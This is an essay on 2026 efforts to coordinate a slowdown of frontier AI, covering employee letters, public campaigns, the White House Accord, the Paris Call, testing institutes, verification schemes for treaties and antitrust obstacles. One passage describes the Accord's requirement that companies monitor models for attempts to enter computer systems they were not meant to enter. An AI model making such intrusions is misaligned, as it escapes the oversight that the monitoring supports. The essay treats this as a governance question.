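*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from employees of AI companies, came out on 28 July 2026. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The number of signatories grew to 1,386 by 6 October, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

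The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories want the option of slowing down later, which they say neither companies nor countries have today. This makes the letter easier to sign than a promise to slow down, because researchers can support it whether they think a slowdown will be necessary next year or probably never.

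The signatories did not rule out voluntary work. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. He also valued the letter for creating "common knowledge", meaning supporters of coordination now know about one another. The German and French socialists needed this kind of knowledge in 1914 but lacked it. But the letter shows only what its signatories want from the government, so a company can't use it to tell whether a rival would slow down.

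OpenAI responded that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. A week after the letter appeared, US congressman Gottheimer issued a statement backing it and calling for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

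In September, a group of state legislators asked all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). The companies would negotiate it together, and third parties would be able to verify it independently. The legislators thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but said they did not view such a framework as a replacement for state, federal or international action. Their position is a version of the claim that company commitments are the best option for now, yet they asked for a joint agreement with outside checks rather than for companies to copy one another.

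Team Human, a campaign aimed at the general public, started on 3 October with support from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It recruits popular YouTube creators, and supporters sign a short statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The participating channels have more than 300 million combined subscriptions, but Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) cautions that this total counts neither unique people nor signatures. The campaign says it paid nobody to join, although the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos about AI safety.

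The plan in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is more specific than the employees' letter. Governments would track the specialised chips used to train frontier models. The United States, China and other major countries would agree to slow down together, and a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would check that they did. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn, but does not appear to have announced a delivery by early December.

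Street protests have been much smaller. enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* reports that about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco in November to demand a treaty between the United States and China against superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence). One protester said that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States did, China would. More than 300 people had marched in London in February to ask the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. Organisers of another London march in November called for tighter regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

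| Campaign | What it demands | Of whom | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Tools for slowing frontier AI if necessary | The US government | An international effort |
| State legislators, September | A pacing framework that outsiders can verify | Frontier developers | An agreement among companies, alongside government action |
| Team Human, October | A global slowdown, chip tracking and a watchdog | Governments, through lawmakers in Washington and Brussels | International agreements |
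| Stop The AI Race, November | A ban on superintelligence | The US and Chinese leaders | A treaty |
| London march, February | Public support for a pause | Heads of AI companies | Company statements |

### How far a movement could get without a treaty

Most of these campaigners treat AI as closer to the slave trade than to suffrage because they believe that whoever slows down alone falls behind. They may be mistaken, since a single company's restraint lowered the risk somewhat in Gan's model, and a company can gain by pausing after an accident, as OpenAI and Anthropic may have done in 2026. But their view deserves weight because many of them work for the companies. Their employers would also benefit from rules that bound rivals, though, and asking the government to act commits nobody at the company to anything in the meantime.

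A strong movement could still make copying work better. In the earlier example of five developers, an adopter gained 2 in reputation for every other developer that had adopted, so adopting was worthwhile only after three others had done so. If public pressure doubled that gain to 4, two others would be enough.

Pressure on this scale could even sustain a safeguard that makes a developer lose its lead. If all five developers adopted such a safeguard, each would get 26 by continuing and 24 by quitting. But if one refused, the other four would each get 16 by continuing and 18 by quitting, so the arrangement would need every developer, including any that the movement could not reach.

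China is the hardest place for a transnational movement to reach. Neither Team Human nor the employees who signed the letter have an obvious way to pressure Chinese developers or the Chinese government, which leaves little room for independent campaigns. The landmine campaign had the same difficulty with Russia and China, and its treaty went ahead without them. For AI, the United States and China are what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states. A slowdown backed by a hundred other governments would achieve little without these two, because the others have few frontier developers to restrain.

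AI campaigns also lack some of the features that helped earlier ones. Anyone can see the link between a weapon and its victim in a photograph of a child who has lost a leg. The catastrophes that the AI campaigns want to prevent have not happened, and experts disagree about what would cause them. Campaigners can point to the break-in at Hugging Face, which one of Team Human's YouTube creators cited as his reason for signing, but its victims were companies rather than individuals.

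Team Human cites as precedents the limits on nuclear weapons, the protection of the ozone layer and the eradication of smallpox. Governments used treaties for the first two and the World Health Organization for the third. Smallpox eradication is the least similar to a slowdown in AI, because a country that vaccinated its people protected them whatever its neighbours did, and no country gained an advantage by keeping the disease.

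## What coordination above the company adds, and whether voluntary promises help or delay it

The fourth premise of the argument for replacement is that once developers copy one another's commitments, no remaining problem needs a common authority. The watchdog that Team Human calls for does not exist, so a fair test of this premise starts from the coordination that did exist by the end of 2026. Companies and governments had made two voluntary agreements, one in Washington and one in Paris. Governments also ran a network of testing institutes, and the United States and China had begun a dialogue.

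### The White House Accord

Six American companies signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for attempts to enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should then read the reports and make sure managers fix the problems.

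It is too early to say whether the Accord has changed what any company does. The companies accepted its deadlines on 3 December, and the first falls at the end of that month. According to Reuters, they are also due to announce by then a process for keeping models out of systems the models have no reason to enter.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judged that the Accord's commitments go little further than what leading developers had already promised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both offered to embed outside evaluators. But Google, Meta and xAI, whose owner SpaceX signed the Accord, had not copied that offer. On paper, the Accord extended outside checks to all three within three weeks of Amodei's essay.

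The Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they settle on a common standard, auditors could use it to compare the companies. Until then, auditors may have to judge each company against the company's own rules, as the auditors of Responsible Care did. The Accord does not specify what auditors must test, and no federal agency supervises it.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* raises one of these questions, since nobody has said which agency decides whether a company has kept its word, or what would count as breaking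 it.

The Accord does not penalize companies that ignore it, but the government has shown that it can pressure them in other ways. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the controls within weeks after informal talks. An official on the White House task force has since said that a company that does not "cooperate" would probably face such controls again. A company that must guess what will provoke the government has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to please officials on matters unrelated to safety.

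### The Paris Call

Nine governments and nine companies were behind the Paris Declaration of 9 November, which its French hosts call the Paris Call, according to the list published by the Dutch government. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

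Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this text and the White House Accord. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign in Paris, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Thirteen companies have signed at least one of the two agreements, and none of them is Chinese.

Besides the common framework for testing models, the signatories promised a public repository for the results. They agreed to strengthen reporting of serious incidents between companies and governments, and to explore whether this requires a new mechanism. Governments are to offer whistleblowers confidential channels and clarify who is liable when large-scale harm crosses a border. A company cannot do most of these jobs by imitating another. It can copy a rival's reporting form, but the reports are useful as warnings only if somebody collects them and can act on them.

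*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the contents, but they would never work without regulators to follow them up. Both criticisms seem right about the declaration as it stands. But the companies promised to comply with standards set or recognised by national authorities, so the declaration could become stronger if those authorities write demanding ones.

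### The state institutes and the US–China dialogue

Britain and the United States founded public institutes for testing AI after the 2023 Bletchley summit. In November 2024 they formed a network with Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the Paris signatories want it to help make tests comparable across countries.

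In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes practised this by running the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and comparing their findings. A common standard depends on such comparisons, because two laboratories can get different results from one model if they word the questions differently. The British and American institutes also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024, with the companies' consent, but had no power to stop either release. China was not among the network's founders.

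In separate talks between the United States and China, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an alert system for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen to advance a dialogue on advanced AI, including sharing good practice on testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

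The table compares these arrangements with copying on the four jobs of governance. The judgements are for early December 2026.

| | Common standard | Coverage | Verification | Response to breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying alone | Weak, with different thresholds at each company | Twelve frameworks, none of them Chinese | Partial at Anthropic and OpenAI | Loss of reputation |
| White House Accord | Partial, with minimum internal standards due in January | Six American companies | Partial, by auditors the companies hire | None of its own |
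| Paris Call | Planned | Nine companies, without Google, Meta or xAI | Weak, with outside evaluation "where appropriate" | None |
| Institute network | Partial, through shared test methods | Developers that agree to testing | Partial, for the models they submit | None |
| US–China dialogue | An exchange of practices at most | Potentially almost every frontier developer | None | A warning channel without a published procedure |

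The coordinating bodies have begun to add something to copying on standards and verification, but they add almost nothing when it comes to dealing with breaches. EU law is the main exception across borders, since the European Commission can fine a developer or recall its model. Defenders of copying can therefore fairly say that, in 2026, most of the international governance on offer is hardly stronger than what companies already do for one another. But copying still can't replace coordinated governance if important problems remain that companies could not solve even in good faith, and at least four problems may fit that description.

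### Inspection across borders

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer both adopted strong frameworks and intended to follow them. Neither could let the other's engineers inspect its data centres without permission from its own government, and neither government is likely to let a foreign company in. Only states can agree on such inspections.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed how such inspections might work. AI chips would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model they are training, and the developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces of it and check that the results matched the fingerprints. If a developer had falsified 5% of the pieces and inspectors reran 60, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But this works only for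 chips that inspectors know about, so governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's compliance. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A state trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues cautioned that engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices.

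Treaty proposals differ mainly in what the inspectors would enforce. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers that use more than a set amount of computing power would undergo audits of their models, security and management. The network of state institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The network already exists but lacks the power to respond to breaches, which the treaty would give it.

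Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. California's framework law applies only above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the threshold for the proposed ban, so the treaty would stop frontier training altogether. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for it does not yet exist.

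Limits on training also miss part of the problem, because a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a task many times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models while they are in use. Commercial technology already supported fifteen of them. But none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which a treaty between great powers would have to address.

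The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed exactly on five. Even so, they suggest that inspectors could soon verify a lot about companies that cooperate, but much less about a government determined to cheat. Governments negotiating a treaty would have to accept imperfect checks, as they have in arms control, or wait for better technology.

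### Theft by foreign governments

A pause protects nobody if a spy can steal the model and continue the work. Developers can copy one another's security rules, but to stop the most capable attackers they would probably also need help from national security agencies, which they can't get by copying one another.

That help can come from a developer's own government, so the problem does not by itself require international governance. Two governments could go further by agreeing not to steal from each other's companies. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither country would support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye observed fewer break-ins by Chinese groups afterwards, though the decline had begun in 2014. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. This suggests that such a promise may help for a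 while, particularly when the thief has other reasons to hold back, but a developer would be unwise to weaken its security because of one.

### Legal cover for slowing down together

In an assurance game, developers can escape the bad outcome by announcing restraint together. This is legally risky in the United States because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Anyone injured by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

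Good intentions are a poor defence to an antitrust claim. A society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, ruling that courts could not accept a defence that competition itself was harmful. A joint promise by AI developers to release models more slowly could meet the same objection, though a shared testing standard that left them free to compete would be easier to defend.

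Copying is much safer legally, because companies that merely behave alike have not made an agreement. But if each is free to change its mind, none can rely on the others. Even a public offer to coordinate can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which sold newspaper inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude, because its chief executive had told analysts how Valassis would set prices if the rival cooperated. A developer that announced it would slow down if its competitors did might face a similar complaint. No authority appears to have challenged a competitor clause in a safety framework, but those clauses concern safeguards rather than prices or the pace of releases.

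According to the Center for AI Safety, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The Center thinks the regular meetings under the White House Accord might serve as the antitrust waiver that Amodei wants, which could make them the Accord's most important provision.

A president's assurance that companies won't face antitrust suits would give them limited protection. The president can tell federal prosecutors not to sue, but can't stop customers or state attorneys general from doing so. Congress could block those suits too, and it has given similar protection before. Under the Defense Production Act, competitors that join a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government have a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used this provision during the covid pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate.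 Even an act of Congress would not bind European competition authorities, so a worldwide slowdown would need the consent of several governments.

Regulators also have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that "pacing" would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers that cannot afford the new burdens. This may be true even if the danger is real. A public authority that approved the terms could allow a delay for testing while forbidding the companies to discuss prices or keep competitors out. The companies could not credibly impose these limits on themselves.

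### Pressure on holdouts

Governments can also put pressure on developers that refuse to take part. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, to combine their markets. A developer could sell there only if it had submitted its models to pre-release tests and independent audits. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, except that the countries setting the terms would have few frontier developers of their own to restrain.

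Speakers at a conference held alongside the UN General Assembly were optimistic about such pressure. According to El Cronista's *UN*, they argued that training a frontier model is so expensive that companies will not build a separate one for each country and will follow the strictest rules everywhere. But companies can also withhold models from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models out of the EU because of uncertainty about the EU's rules.

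The earlier example shows how large the coalition's market would have to be. A developer gained 6 by refusing an ordinary safeguard while the other four adopted it, and 14 by refusing one that meant losing the lead. If its worldwide business is worth 60, exclusion from a fifth of its market would lose it 12. That is enough to make it adopt the ordinary safeguard, but the coalition would need almost a quarter of the market to make it adopt the one that means losing the lead. American and Chinese developers can each rely on a huge home market, so middle powers are more likely to secure audits than a pause.

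### The case against relying on governments

Treaties can take longer than AI development allows. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before opening it for signature in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. The final statement of the February 2025 Paris AI summit only acknowledged the need to cooperate on governance. *Regulate or stagnate* (European Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) reports that more than 60 countries, including China, signed it, but the United States and Britain rejected even that.

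Governments can act faster after a frightening accident. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they had negotiated a convention that obliges countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. But it would be reckless to rely on a similar warning for AI, because an accident might be too minor to prompt a treaty or so severe that it leaves no time to negotiate one.

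Inspectors can't force a country to comply either. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons.

An international body with the power to stop training runs would decide who may build an extremely powerful technology. The governments that controlled the body could favour their own companies or use its monitoring equipment to spy. Baker and colleagues themselves warned that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

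Early rules may also be wrong and hard to change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature regulation could be ill-conceived, while rigorous research on the risks might take decades. He therefore favoured publishing rough commitments early and revising them often, as a software company does with its first product. For example, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but Ansari suggests that a developer might match the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by training one with only 10²⁴ and giving it more computing power when it runs. A company can correct such a threshold in its next framework, whereas a treaty's members must agree on the change. The Montreal Protocol's members managed this because they had built regular revision into the treaty.

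Finally, the most important governments may refuse to coordinate. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate AI. Copying doesn't need a government's signature, and parts of the Seoul text appeared in China's industry pledge when only one Chinese company had signed the original. But developers that copy are still subject to their governments, and if Washington or Beijing wants its companies to race, a shared framework will not protect a company that declines.

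### Ostrom's overlapping authorities

Most of these objections apply to a single worldwide body more than to coordination in general. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying arrangements that fall between a central authority and no authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described villages and fishing communities that had shared pastures, irrigation canals and fisheries for generations without ruining them, often with little help from the state.

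The communities that succeeded in her work did more than copy one another and built coordinating layers of their own, although some people cite her work as proof that users can govern themselves by example. These communities decided who could use the resource and let users help make the rules. They appointed monitors who answered to the users and imposed penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. Larger systems nested local bodies inside regional ones.

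Ostrom applied the idea of polycentric governance to global problems in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009). A polycentric system has many centres of authority that overlap and act partly independently. She argued that cities, companies and states should not wait for a global treaty, because they could reduce emissions now, learn from one another and build trust. She also warned that these efforts could shift pollution elsewhere, produce inconsistent rules and attract free riders, and she did not think they could replace a global agreement.

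Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about AI governance in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They consider a central regulator premature and prefer a "network of networks", in which one body can carry on if another fails and governments can see which experiments work. Their model is the internet, which has no central government, though they admit that engineers had to add much of its security and privacy later. They also concede that some agreements can't be built from the bottom up. For example, no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

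Polycentric governance, in which several bodies have overlapping roles, suits AI because it is uncertain which tests and safeguards work. The world already has something like it, but overlapping bodies make up for one another's weaknesses only where those weaknesses differ. The two voluntary agreements, the institute network and the US–China dialogue all lack a penalty for a developer that breaks its commitments, and a fifth body of the same kind would not add one.

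### Do voluntary promises prepare the law or postpone it?

On one view, voluntary promises are a trial run for the law that leaves regulators with tested procedures and people who know how to use them. California, New York and the EU built on the frameworks in this way. The Accord includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

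The opposing view is that companies volunteer just enough to avoid regulation. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, people must spend time and money to campaign for regulation, so they campaign only if they expect the benefits to outweigh what they spend. Companies can prevent a campaign by improving their conduct until campaigning no longer seems worthwhile.

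Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 30. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 70. If companies volunteer a measure worth 70, the law would add only 30, so the public gains nothing by campaigning. The public still has 70 and the companies avoid the stricter rule, so both sides can be at least as well off without the law. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this mechanism in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more where membership of conservation groups was higher, which the researchers used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

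This account of pre-emption is more favourable than the one critics usually give, but AI meets its conditions poorly. The public has to know what the voluntary measure is worth. If people believe a framework is worth 70 when it is worth 20, they don't campaign for a law and get 50 less than they expected. The frameworks' low scores and Responsible Care's record on pollution show how this could happen. The bargain also leaves out people in other countries. A catastrophe would harm them too, but American companies have less reason to offer them anything because they can't vote for an American law.

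The politics of the Accord fits the model in some respects. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, described the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. It came five weeks before the congressional elections, and a poll at the time found that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter rules for AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson has called for voluntary commitments, while other members of Congress have introduced bills with binding ones. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, suspects that Amodei's proposals could serve the same purpose, although Amodei's essay also called for regulation of every American frontier company.

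None of this proves that the Accord has delayed a law. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute in the years before the Accord, and the same president and speaker might have blocked one anyway. Showing delay would require evidence that the Accord led legislators to drop a bill they would otherwise have supported, and ten weeks is too short a time to establish that.

There is better evidence that voluntary promises prepare the way for binding rules, but only within single jurisdictions, and those rules can be revoked. After the voluntary White House commitments of July 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that October requiring developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Internationally, voluntary pledges have so far led mostly to more voluntary pledges. The Paris signatories said the Seoul Commitments laid the groundwork for their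 own text, which was still voluntary two and a half years later.

On both views, a credible threat of law improves voluntary promises. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies offer nothing if the public cannot plausibly win a law. Legislators who want to use the Accord as preparation could therefore pass a statute that takes effect only if the companies miss their deadlines or the auditors find serious failures. The companies could still show what works, but could no longer wait until public attention moved on.
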